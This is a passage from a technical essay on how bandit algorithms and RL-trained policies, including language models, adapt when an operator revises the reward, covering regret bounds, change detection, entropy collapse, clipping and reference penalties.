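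These formulas require a known end date, which a deployed system doesn't have. If changes instead arrive at a steady rate of r per round, the window becomes 2√(log(1/r)/r), regardless of how long the system runs. An operator who revises the objective every 100,000 rounds would choose a window of about 2,100 rounds. Regret then grows linearly, by about 0.01 per round, ignoring constant factors.

Garivier and Moulines also ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds with three arms, which gave a reward 50%, 30% and 40% of the time. The third arm's rate rose to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back to 40% at round 5,000. The two forgetting rules, one with a window of about 1,200 rounds, quickly came to play mostly the best arm after each change. UCB-1 reacted very fast to the first change, but after the second it took a very long time to return to the first arm.

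The difference comes from the number of observations behind each average. Calculating from the UCB-1 formula and the average payoffs, the third arm was played about 210 times in the first 3,000 rounds. UCB-1 was still playing it about once every 40 rounds, so it soon detected the improvement, and each win raised the average enough to lead to more plays. By round 5,000 the arm had about 2,200 plays and an average near 0.85. After its payoff rate fell back to 40%, UCB-1 kept playing it round after round, but it took more than 4,000 further plays to bring the average down to 0.55.

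The second delay therefore comes from memory, as the plain average's delay did in the previous section. Only the first change was hidden, and it came early and affected a close runner-up. If it had come after a million stable rounds, the same improvement could have gone unnoticed for about 16,000 rounds.

Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, call this effect of accumulated data "belief inertia" and construct problems that exploit it. In one of them, scaled here to two arms and a million rounds, both arms give no reward for the first 30,000 rounds, so a standard UCB rule plays them equally often. One arm then starts to give a reward of 1 on every play, and the other 0.043. If the rule plays the worse arm first after the change, that arm's average reward rises just fast enough to offset its shrinking exploration bonus, and the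 rule keeps playing it for the remaining 970,000 rounds. This happens half the time, so the expected regret is about 464,000.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem on its own. *Epsilon-greedy* picks an arm at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise plays the one with the best average, so it keeps sampling every arm. Mendelson and Tadmor show that, whatever the share, it still loses at least T/8 over T rounds on some problem with at most one change, because the new observations have to outweigh all the old ones. A learner has to both sample the neglected arm and give old results less weight.

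Their main result concerns the sliding window itself. For every window length, some problem with at most one change causes a regret of at least

(1/20) × the smaller of T and (K log T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

A learner with a short window keeps discarding the evidence for a small but real difference between arms. If the window is long, outdated rewards can keep it choosing the wrong arm until they leave the window. Other algorithms achieve regret of order √T on the same problems, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. Mendelson and Tadmor's result is compatible with Garivier and Moulines's bound, which assumes a fixed gap between arms and gets worse as the gap shrinks. Mendelson and Tadmor instead choose the gap to suit the window and the length of the run.

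This result has little practical importance for an operator. With two arms and a million rounds, the proven minimum is only about 1,500. Garivier and Moulines quote a guarantee of order √(T log T) for EXP3.S, a randomised rule. With all constants included, the sliding window's minimum exceeds that guarantee only after more than a trillion rounds.

### Gradual drift and an unknown number of changes

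When rewards drift a little every day, counting changes makes little sense. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) instead set a *variation budget* V, which caps the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any arm's average reward. They proved that with K arms and T rounds, the worst-case regret is at least of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and they gave a policy that achieves this up to a factor logarithmic in K.

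For a million rounds and V = 1, that is roughly 10,000, ten times the √T limit. The worst case spreads the budget over about 100 batches of 10,000 rounds, and in each batch a randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by 0.01. Telling such arms apart takes about 10,000 observations, so by the time the learner could identify the best one, another has replaced it. A single clear revision can use up the same budget in one step and cause much less regret, so the variation budget, like the random walk, is a better model of users' shifting tastes than of an operator's edits. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that periodic resets, a sliding window and discounting can all achieve the best possible order of regret under such a budget.

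All these methods need settings that depend on how much the rewards will change, which an operator rarely knows for changes in the world. Later algorithms estimate it as they run. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) describes one called AdSwitch, which stops playing arms that look inferior but tests them again at random, more often as it detects more changes. For each test, it picks a size of change at random and plays the arm enough times in a row to detect a change of that size. AdSwitch achieves regret of order √(ΥKT log T) without being given the number of changes Υ.

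Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, improved on this with a bound that counts a change only when a different arm becomes the best. Revisions that alter many rewards but leave the best behaviour the same are therefore not counted. These algorithms need no tuning, but the √T limit applies to them too.

### Detecting a change

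A learner can also keep all its data until a statistical test indicates a change, and then start again. The classic test is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Suppose users normally accept a certain kind of suggestion 50% of the time and the operator wants to catch a fall to 40%. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero and never goes below it. Each rejection adds log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, because rejections are more likely at the 40% rate. Each acceptance adds log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The test signals a change when the score crosses a threshold.

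While the true rate is 50%, the score tends to fall by 0.02 per sample and stays near zero. At 40% it rises by an average of 0.0201 per sample, which is the KL divergence of the new acceptance rate from the old one. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, so a threshold of about log 10,000, or 9.2, keeps them to roughly one per 10,000 samples. The score then takes about 9.2/0.0201 ≈ 460 samples to reach the threshold after the fall. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, give the general formula:

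detection delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / KL divergence

Reducing false alarms a hundredfold, to one per million samples, raises the delay only from about 460 samples to about 690. The size of the change matters much more. A fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,840 samples to detect, four times as many as a fall twice as large. Only samples of the behaviour in question count towards these totals. A service as busy as Cursor's Tab would collect 460 reactions to a common kind of suggestion within seconds, but it would need 4.6 million rounds to collect them for a kind that the learner shows once in 10,000 rounds.

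Bandit algorithms with a change detector usually force the learner to play every arm regularly, even those that look clearly inferior. For two arms, a million rounds and one change, the rate that Besson and colleagues recommend works out to about one play of each arm every 1,400 rounds. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines forced plays, a detector and an ordinary bandit algorithm. It splits the resulting regret into the regret from forced plays, the loss during the detection delay, and the normal regret from learning after each restart. A false alarm or a missed change can add far more regret, so the proof also has to show that both are rare. Zhang notes that guarantees of this type depend on conditions such as enough time between changes, or changes large enough to detect.

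The learner's ordinary behaviour also affects how fast it can detect a change. In a stock-control problem, Chen and colleagues found that keeping the inventory full reveals a shift in demand soonest, presumably because a shop that sells out can't observe how much more its customers wanted. However, the shop earns less by keeping its shelves full than it would under the most profitable policy.

### Revisions that the learner can detect without exploring

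The √T limit depends on changes that don't affect the rewards of the current behaviour. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, study a controller that must cancel all predictable movement in a machine's output. When its model of the machine is right, only random disturbance remains. If the machine changes, the old settings no longer cancel everything and the output becomes more variable, so the controller can detect the change without experiments. Its regret is logarithmic for each change. Madhusudanarao and Singh contrast this with bandits, where an arm can change unobserved while it isn't selected. Their result requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart, and it excludes changes that leave the old settings optimal.

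The counterpart in bandits is a change that affects all arms together, as when a factory's sensors all respond to the same fault. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) study this case in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*. Their algorithm compares older with newer rewards and drops the older ones when the averages differ too much. Since the arm in use changes along with the rest, the algorithm needs no forced exploration, and it keeps logarithmic regret when nothing changes. *Distribution-dependent and Time-uniform Bounds for Piecewise i.i.d Bandits* (Mukherjee and Maillard, 2019) also gives logarithmic bounds for simultaneous changes. Besson and colleagues describe another exception, in which rewards can only fall. A neglected arm then can't improve unseen, and the learner will observe any fall in the arm it is playing.

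When an operator adds a penalty for something the system does often, the system's rewards change straight away. A new bonus for something it has almost stopped doing can go unnoticed for a long time, as in the example of Cursor returning to the 25% threshold. An operator that adds such a bonus without telling the learner should expect a slower response than to a penalty of the same size.

### What an announcement buys

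An operator who announces a revision can restart the bandit algorithm at that moment. Each period between revisions is then an ordinary stable problem, and the learner incurs logarithmic regret in each one. Mukherjee and Maillard benchmark against a learner that knows the change points.

Restarting a learner when its objective changes can greatly reduce its regret. For example, two arms worth 0.5 and 0.4 might swap values halfway through a million rounds. If UCB-1 restarts at the swap, it plays the worse arm about 600 times in each half, for a total regret of about 120. Sliding-window UCB, with the 7,400-round window that suits one unannounced change, has to test the worse arm about 285 times in every window. Over the whole run, this testing adds up to a regret of about 3,800, before counting the delay after the swap. (Both regret figures come from the UCB formulas with ξ = ½ and average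 rewards.) Nearly all the difference comes from the repeated testing needed because a change could come at any time.

Several of the limits in this section therefore don't apply when the operator announces a revision. The learner doesn't have to keep trying neglected arms in case the operator has changed their rewards, so Theorem 13 and the √T limit that follows from it don't apply. The learner also doesn't have to choose a window length that suits the frequency of revisions, or trade detection delay against false alarms.

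The learner still has to find out which arm is now best, and in the example above this takes about 600 plays of each inferior arm. Testing 500 such arms would take more than half of each period.

An operator who also announces what changed can reduce this loss by rescoring past sessions, including those with suggestions the learner no longer shows. But a neglected suggestion has few past observations. If the learner had shown one only 210 times with 30% acceptance, its recomputed value under the 25% threshold would be 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, which is too uncertain to decide whether to show it. The learner could limit its new exploration to borderline cases like this one.

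Users' tastes can also change without any announcement. If a change concerns only neglected behaviours, the √T limit still applies, and an operator that stops all exploration because it announces its own revisions would miss the change.

A bandit algorithm is easy to restart because its memory is a table of averages and counts that can be cleared. A policy-gradient model has no such table, and after long training it may almost never try some actions.

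## Why long training on the old objective slows the switch

Past training shapes a policy-gradient model such as Tab through its *policy*, the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Long training on one objective pushes those probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the objective then changes, a model that shows a suggestion 99.99% of the time takes about ten times as long to change its behaviour as one that shows it 99.9% of the time, even though users can't tell the two apart.

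### The way back takes as long as the way out

Suppose a model chooses between two actions, A and B, in one situation, and A earns Δ more reward than B under the old objective. The model chooses A with probability p. Most such models compute a score for each action, called a *logit*, and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The vast majority of practitioners use softmax, according to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022). With two actions, p depends only on A's score minus B's. This difference, θ, is the *log-odds* of A, ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 when both actions are equally likely and about 4.6 when the model chooses A with 99% probability.

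The average reward rises by Δ per unit of p, and p rises by p(1−p) per unit of θ. If training follows the exact gradient and θ is the only parameter, then

change in θ per update = ηΔp(1−p)

where η is the step size (the μ of the adaptive filter). Since 1/(p(1−p)) equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ), integrating from even odds up to θ gives

updates needed = (2θ + 2 sinh θ)/(ηΔ)

Here 2 sinh θ means e^θ − e^(−θ). For large θ it nearly equals the odds p/(1−p), so each extra nine in the probability, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the time by about ten.

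| Probability of A | Log-odds θ | Updates from even odds, in units of 1/(ηΔ) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 10,017 |

Now the operator revises the objective so that B earns Δ more than A. The change in θ reverses sign, but the factor p(1−p) is the same at every p. The policy therefore retraces its path at the same speed, and returning to even odds takes exactly as many updates as moving away from them did. If each action has its own logit, both logits move and all the times halve, but the return still takes as many updates as the move away.

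A plain average also needs as many new observations as old ones to get halfway, but the policy's response has a very different shape. Starting from 99.99%, the policy spends 9,909 of the 10,017 units getting down to 99%. It then needs 95 units to reach 90%, 13 to reach even odds, and only 13 more to choose B 90% of the time. An operator who plots the model's behaviour would see an almost flat line for 99% of the wait, and might conclude that the revision had failed. The log-odds are more informative, because half of their fall to zero happens during this period, but they also start slowly, dropping only from 9.2 to 8.5 in the first 5,000 units.

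The wait is inversely proportional to the size of the new gap. In the Tab example, raising the threshold from 25% to 40% turned an average gain of 0.05 into a loss of 0.10, so undoing the original training takes half as many updates as that training did. If Cursor later returns to 25%, undoing the training at 40% takes twice as many updates as that training did. Because a softmax probability never reaches zero, the model does eventually recover, unlike the bandit learner that hid such suggestions indefinitely.

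*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a softmax policy attains the optimum only as its parameters go to infinity. The log-odds therefore keep growing for as long as training on the old objective continues, although the reward hardly changes. Raising the probability of the action that the old objective rewards most from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the reward by 0.0009Δ per decision and adds 9,000 units to a later correction.

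These figures assume exact gradients, which are computed from the true values of both actions. A real learner that picks the old action 99.99% of the time tries B only about once in 10,000 decisions, which adds to the delay. But even if the operator announced the revision and supplied the exact value of every action, a model using the same update rule would still need the time given by the formula.

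The *natural policy gradient* removes the factor p(1−p) by rescaling each step to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. With two actions, it moves the log-odds by ηΔ per update, whatever p is. Going from 99.99% to even odds then takes 9.2 units instead of 10,017. However, the log-odds also grow at this constant rate under the old objective, so after 10,000 units of old training they stand at 10,000, and returning to even odds takes another 10,000 units. The return likewise takes as long as the old training under any rule whose step is proportional to the reward gap and otherwise depends only on the current policy. Shortening the return requires stopping the log-odds from growing.

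An operator who has examples of the new behaviour can instead train the model to imitate B. This moves the log-odds by ηp per update, which is close to the full step size when the model almost always chooses A. A model that chooses A 99.99% of the time reaches even odds after about 10/η updates. The gradient is large because imitation raises the probability of the example directly, whereas reinforcement learning weights each action by how often the model would choose it.

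### A slightly worse action can hold the policy back

With three actions, the delay can be longer than a simple reversal would suggest. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and exact gradients. The policy starts with 94% on the worst action, as it might after an operator's change makes the previously favoured action the worst. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two starting values are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

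Each logit grows at a rate equal to the action's probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. From the unfavourable start, the average reward is 0.149. The best action's logit grows at 0.01 × 0.851, or 0.0085, and the second-best action's at 0.05 × 0.751, or 0.038. The second-best action is only slightly worse but five times as common, so it gains most of the probability that the worst action loses. An operator would see the reward climb quickly from 0.15 towards 0.9 and then stay there for thousands of updates. The operator might mistake this plateau for the final result because the improvement is so large.

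In problems with many successive decisions, the delays can compound. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of situations with at most three actions each. The number of updates needed to converge in one situation is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed two situations earlier. If one situation takes 1,000 updates, the situation two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the one two places after that about 5.6 million, ignoring constants. The total grows at least exponentially with how far ahead the policy must look, even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be as hard as possible, so it doesn't predict the delay in an ordinary product, but it does rule out a general guarantee that softmax policy gradients will follow a revision in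 reasonable time.

### Update rules that recover faster

In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) named two faults of softmax: a "gravity well", which makes the result sensitive to the starting parameters, and "damping", which slows convergence. They proposed the *escort transform*, which computes probabilities from powers of the scores instead of exponentials.

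In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) kept softmax but changed how the learner estimates the gradient from one sampled action. The usual estimate multiplies the difference between the reward and a baseline (a running average of past rewards) by a vector that shrinks to zero as the policy becomes certain, so even a very low reward has almost no effect on a nearly certain policy. The alternate estimate changes only the chosen action's score, by the full difference between reward and baseline. The two estimates have the same average when the baseline is correct.

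A slow baseline speeds up recovery from a sudden change, although it would be a defect in an adaptive filter. Suppose the operator lowers the reward of the current behaviour by D. The baseline still reflects the old rewards and closes a fraction β of the gap at each step. Until it catches up, rewards fall below it, which lowers the score of the current action by a total of about ηD/β, where η is the learning rate. With η = 1, D = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the score drops by 10, enough to cut the action's probability from 99.99% to below 50%.

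Garg and colleagues tested the idea on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Halfway through 200,000 steps, they swapped the left and right actions. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the usual estimate never recovered. The alternate estimate had performed about as well before the swap and did recover, and its policy suddenly became more random when the actions changed. Its advantage was smaller on Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm. The escort transform did slightly better than the alternate estimate on MountainCar and worse on Acrobot.

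The method works best when the revision lowers the reward for what the model already does. If the operator adds a bonus for a neglected action, the current rewards stay the same and the baseline remains correct. Only random noise in the rewards can then move the policy, and in a three-action test without noise, it didn't recover at all. A baseline that is too low is harmful because it makes the current action look better than expected. Garg and colleagues did not test the estimate with the batch methods that are common for language models.

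Mei and Osband (2026) address the three-action trap in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The worst action lowers the average reward, so the second-best action looks better than average and the policy comes to prefer it more strongly. Their rule multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on the action's advantage times its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability. Actions that are both rare and worse than average get a weight near zero. From the starting point where the ordinary method takes more than 7,000 updates, the new rule reaches the best action much faster.

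Mei and Osband prove, for the version that ignores all below-average actions, that the time to leave the trap is at most

(4K/(Δε)) × log(probability of the trapping action / probability of the best action)

where K is the number of actions, Δ the reward gap between those two actions, and ε the initial probability of everything except the trapping action. The bound applies while the best action has a fair share of ε. It is logarithmic in the ratio of probabilities, but it also contains 1/ε, which is 10,000 for a policy at 99.99%. With only two actions there is no third one to ignore, and working through the rule's equations gives an escape no faster than the ordinary gradient's. The rule therefore helps when a mediocre alternative gets in the way of the best action, and not with a plain reversal.

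The proof also assumes that each situation has its own parameters. Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which situations share parameters and the rule settles on a policy that isn't optimal. In an image-classification test with a shared network, the rule still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

### Why reinforcement learning makes language models less random

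A language model chooses one token at a time from tens of thousands of options. Researchers measure how spread out its choices are with *entropy*, the average surprisal of the tokens it produces. A model that always continues in the same way has an entropy of zero. With only two options, entropy is 0.056 nats if the model picks one of them 99% of the time, and 0.001 nats if it picks that one 99.99% of the time.

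Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive how one policy-gradient update changes it. In simplified form,

change in entropy ∝ −average of [π(a) × A(a) × L(a)]

where π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) its advantage, and L(a) its log-probability relative to the average. Rewarding a token that is already likely sharpens the distribution and lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one flattens it. A well-pretrained model usually gives good answers a higher probability than bad ones, so most rewards go to likely tokens and entropy falls.

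When an operator starts to penalise what the model usually does, entropy should rise instead of falling, but the size of the rise still depends on how much randomness is left. With two actions, the formula gives a change proportional to p²(1−p)², where p is the probability of the usual action. At p = 99.99%, that factor is about one in 100 million.

The training method affects how fast entropy falls. In *GRPO*, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates. *RLOO* compares each answer with the average of the others and, in experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, used each batch for a single update. They found that GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy over a training run, and RLOO removed considerably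 less.

Comparing answers within a group makes saturation worse, because when all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With 16 answers per prompt and a 1-in-10,000 chance of the new behaviour in each answer, only about one group in 625 contains an example. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when a penalty is the only difference between those rewards, doubling it to speed up the correction leaves the updates unchanged.

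Petrenko and colleagues also tested how well a trained model learns something new. They trained Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one of two kinds of task: problems from American mathematics competitions, or AppWorld, where the model writes code to operate simulated apps. They then took the best checkpoint and continued training on the other kind. At the best checkpoints of the first stage, entropy had changed as follows:

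| Method in the first stage | Entropy after mathematics | Entropy after AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −47% | −64% |
| DAPO (GRPO-style training with more room for rare tokens to grow) | +158% | +40% |
| REPO-R (GRPO with active control of entropy) | +91% | −9% |

The GRPO models did significantly worse in the second stage than the models that had kept their entropy, in both orders and averaged over three runs. REPO-R weakens rewards for common tokens and strengthens them for rare ones, and it adjusts how strongly it does this whenever entropy moves away from its starting level.

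The second task in this test was new but did not contradict the first, whereas an operator's revision often penalises exactly what the earlier training rewarded. The handicap could well be larger after such a revision. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) supports this expectation. It reports that entropy falls further on prompts like those used in training than on others, which implies that a model is most rigid in the situations where the operator has trained it most.

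A model can learn without losing entropy. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial level. The model's accuracy on a competition test kept rising and ended above that of a model trained without the bonus. They traced most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages, and found that the collapse was worse with less varied training data and with more updates per batch.

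The base model matters too. With the older Qwen 2.5 32B, Petrenko and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which GRPO kept its entropy and RLOO lost it. An operator has to measure how rigid a model has become, because knowing the training method isn't enough to predict it.

When a policy chooses a token with a probability p above about 0.9999999, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1−p to exactly zero, so the gradient for that token vanishes. Petrenko and colleagues found that this affected 30% to 40% of tokens, many of them programming syntax or fixed formatting. By the two-action formula, a policy at that probability would need more than 8 million units to return to even odds. Recomputing the affected terms in 64-bit arithmetic fixes the rounding, although it had little effect on the overall results. A revised objective that requires a new output format might run into this problem, but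 one that changes the content of answers usually wouldn't.

### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Operators can also undo saturation by returning to a model that hasn't yet saturated. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a method for a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web over as many as 75 rounds of tool use. The method tracks moving averages of entropy and of the answers' scores. If entropy drops sharply while the scores stay flat for several checks in a row, it restores the last checkpoint from before the drop, together with the optimiser's internal state. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

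The new branch resumed from step 20. By step 25 it had recovered its entropy and scored higher on a validation benchmark than the original run. This is a single comparison, and the new branch differed in both the entropy bonus and the learning rate, so it doesn't show which change helped.

The two-action formula suggests that a rollback could save far more time after the objective is reversed. A checkpoint at 99% takes 108 units to return to even odds, compared with 10,017 for one at 99.99%. But the rollback would discard whatever else the model had learned since the checkpoint. The trigger used by Tai and colleagues would also be unsuitable, because it fires when the score is flat, and a revision that penalises current behaviour makes the score drop at once.

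### Clipping as a speed limit

Many language-model training methods, including GRPO, use a safeguard from *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). PPO divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that produced the data. A rewarded token stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a penalised token stops once it falls below 1 − ε, where ε is commonly 0.2.

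If this were a strict cap, each round could raise a probability by at most 20%. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 is a 500-fold increase, which would take 35 rounds (1.2³⁴ is about 492). With five-hour rounds like Composer's, that is just over a week, though Cursor has not said whether it clips. Starting from one in a million would take 72 rounds. The old behaviour could fall much faster, from 99.9% to 41% in four cuts of 20%, so the speed of the switch would be limited by how fast the rare new behaviour could grow.

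In practice, clipping doesn't strictly bound the ratio. Tai and colleagues write that it "limits the incentive" for a large change. The first update on a fresh batch starts with every ratio at 1, so it can overshoot the limit. Updates for other tokens can also change a clipped token's probability through shared parameters. The 35 rounds are therefore a rough guide, not a minimum. If the policy is strongly saturated, the ordinary gradient may slow the switch more than clipping does, because the new behaviour has to appear in the data before clipping can matter.

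Clipping also affects how quickly a model can regain its randomness. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if all ratios stay within the limits, a round can change the entropy at any step by no more than those percentages. With a 20% limit, a model that had lost 90% of its entropy would need at least 13 rounds to recover it.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, so a rare token's probability can rise faster than it can fall. The strict-cap calculation then gives 26 rounds instead of 35. Jin and colleagues found that the higher limit prevented entropy collapse, while loosening the lower limit to 28% made the collapse worse. Removing both limits preserved more entropy than the default and caused no instability when each batch was used for only a few updates. An operator who wants a fast correction may therefore be able to relax the upper limit.

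Small errors can undo this benefit. Petrenko and colleagues found that some common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes rewarded tokens hit the upper limit too early. The rounding changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but when they corrected it and trained in a more precise number format, entropy under DAPO rose instead of collapsing.

### The penalty for leaving a reference model

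Operators often limit how far training can take a model by penalising its distance from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, the measure of difference that also governs how fast a test can detect a change. The best policy for this combined objective is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

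The best policy's log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Training moves the log-odds toward this finite value, so they stay bounded however long it continues.

If the reference gives every action the same probability, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues proved in their paper on convergence rates that this bonus makes the policy approach its optimum exponentially fast, whereas without it the shortfall in reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The optimum with the bonus is slightly wrong, because the policy still gives some probability to inferior actions.

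In the two-action case, suppose an entropy bonus holds the probability of the old action, A, at 99%. When the reward gap reverses, the bonus and the new reward both push the policy away from A. Numerical integration shows that the policy returns to even odds in about 63 units, whether the old training lasted a week or a year. However, the model takes the wrong action 1% of the time even when the objective never changes. An entropy bonus is also not always enough in practice. On MountainCar, Garg and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they added one to the usual gradient estimate.

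A reference policy that already favours the old behaviour causes a different problem. Suppose it chooses A 99% of the time, which is log-odds of 4.6, and the revised objective gives B an advantage worth 3 in log-odds. The best policy then has log-odds of 1.6 in favour of A and still chooses A 83% of the time. This is a steady-state error, because the model has already reached the optimum of the operator's objective. To bring A down to 1%, B's advantage would have to be worth 9.2, which requires a reward gap about three times as large or a β about a third as large.

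The operator can also replace the reference. If the current policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum is another 3 units away, with A at 20%. One more replacement lowers A to 1.2%. After each reset, further training can remove part of the error that would otherwise be permanent, though this takes time. *ProRL* (2025), a study by researchers at Nvidia, kept a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving for more than 2,000 training steps by periodically making a recent version of the model the reference and restarting the optimiser.

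Regular resets slow the switch if the objective later changes. Ten resets under the old objective, each adding 3 to the log-odds, would leave the log-odds at 30, and undoing that takes about ten resets in the other direction. The penalty then no longer keeps the policy from saturating. If the revision is announced, the operator can do better by going back to a reference from before the model acquired the old preference. If that reference chose A 60% of the time, the new optimum is to choose A 7% of the time after a single change.

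Some recent methods drop the reference penalty, exempt some tokens from it, or reset the reference repeatedly. Petrenko and colleagues list these methods and cite evidence that the penalty limits how much a policy can learn. Dropping the penalty removes this source of steady-state error but also removes the limit on the log-odds, so the operator needs another way to control saturation.

### When the network itself learns more slowly

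The delay described so far comes from the policy's probabilities, but a neural network can also lose *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning new things at the original rate. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues established the effect in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Nature, 2024) by training networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. A preprint of the work reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. The tasks did not get harder, so the network had become worse at learning them. In a reinforcement-learning test, a simulated walking robot also performed progressively worse as the friction of the ground kept changing.

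One cause is that the weights grow during training. Many networks normalise the signals between layers, so a layer's output depends on the direction of its weights, not their size. If the weights become three times as large, the gradient shrinks to a third, and a change of a given size turns the weights only a third as far. The effective step size is therefore a ninth of what it was, even though the operator hasn't changed the learning rate.

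Plain gradient descent lengthens the weight vectors of normalised layers. The gradient is at right angles to the weights, so each step makes them slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of its other sides. If the data keep producing gradients of similar strength for a given weight direction, the squared length grows like √t and the effective step size falls like 1/√t. A constant learning rate then behaves like the decaying schedule that slows an adaptive filter as observations accumulate.

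Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, can offset their growth and keep the effective step size constant. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and Effective Learning Rates in Reinforcement Learning*, instead rescale the weights to a fixed length during training. Another cause is that some units stop responding to any input and so receive no gradient. Dohare and colleagues address this with *continual backpropagation*, which repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to new random values. FADE, which lets old weights decay, works similarly.

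The evidence for large language models is mixed. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse after instruction tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But they attribute this to parameters that had become more sensitive to change, so that fine-tuning damaged existing abilities, whereas in a network with shrinking effective steps, updates have too little effect. *ProRL*'s steady gains over 2,000 steps are also evidence that loss of plasticity isn't inevitable, though its resets may have prevented one.

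Petrenko and colleagues' GRPO models learned the second task poorly, more likely because they had stopped exploring enough than because they had lost plasticity. Growing weights are an unlikely explanation, because the experiment froze the model's original weights and trained only small added matrices, and the methods that kept entropy high did much better with the same set-up.

An operator could check which problem a model has by training a copy on examples of the new behaviour. Learning from examples bypasses the saturated probabilities, so a copy that learns at the normal rate still has its plasticity. If the copy learns slowly, more exploration won't be enough, and the operator would have to restore an earlier checkpoint or reset parts of the network.

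## Spreading a new reward to situations the system has not revisited

Cursor's Tab receives its reward as soon as the user accepts or rejects a suggestion. A coding agent, by contrast, may choose a design in its first minute and get the test results only fifty actions later. If the operator changes the reward for the final outcome, the best early choice may change too, and the agent may not have faced that choice since the reward changed.

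### States, values and bootstrapping

Reinforcement-learning theory calls the situation a learner is in a *state*. The *value* of a state is the total reward the learner expects from there on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so early rewards count for more. A learner can also store a value for each action in each state, and the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

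value of an action = reward received now + γ × value of the best action in the next state

Many learners use the right-hand side as a target for the left. This method, called *bootstrapping*, corrects one estimate using another. It lets the learner update before a sequence ends, but any error in a later state's value passes to the states before it.

Suppose an agent starts at a fork between two one-way corridors. Each has three squares, A, B and C, with an exit after C. The left exit pays 4, the right exit pays 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving from the left-hand C is worth 4, so B is worth 3.6, A is worth 3.24, and turning left at the fork is worth 2.916. Turning right is worth 1.458. The operator now cuts the left exit's reward to 1 and changes nothing else. Turning left is then worth 0.729, so turning right becomes the better choice, even though the changed reward is four moves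 from the fork.

### Three ways to follow the change

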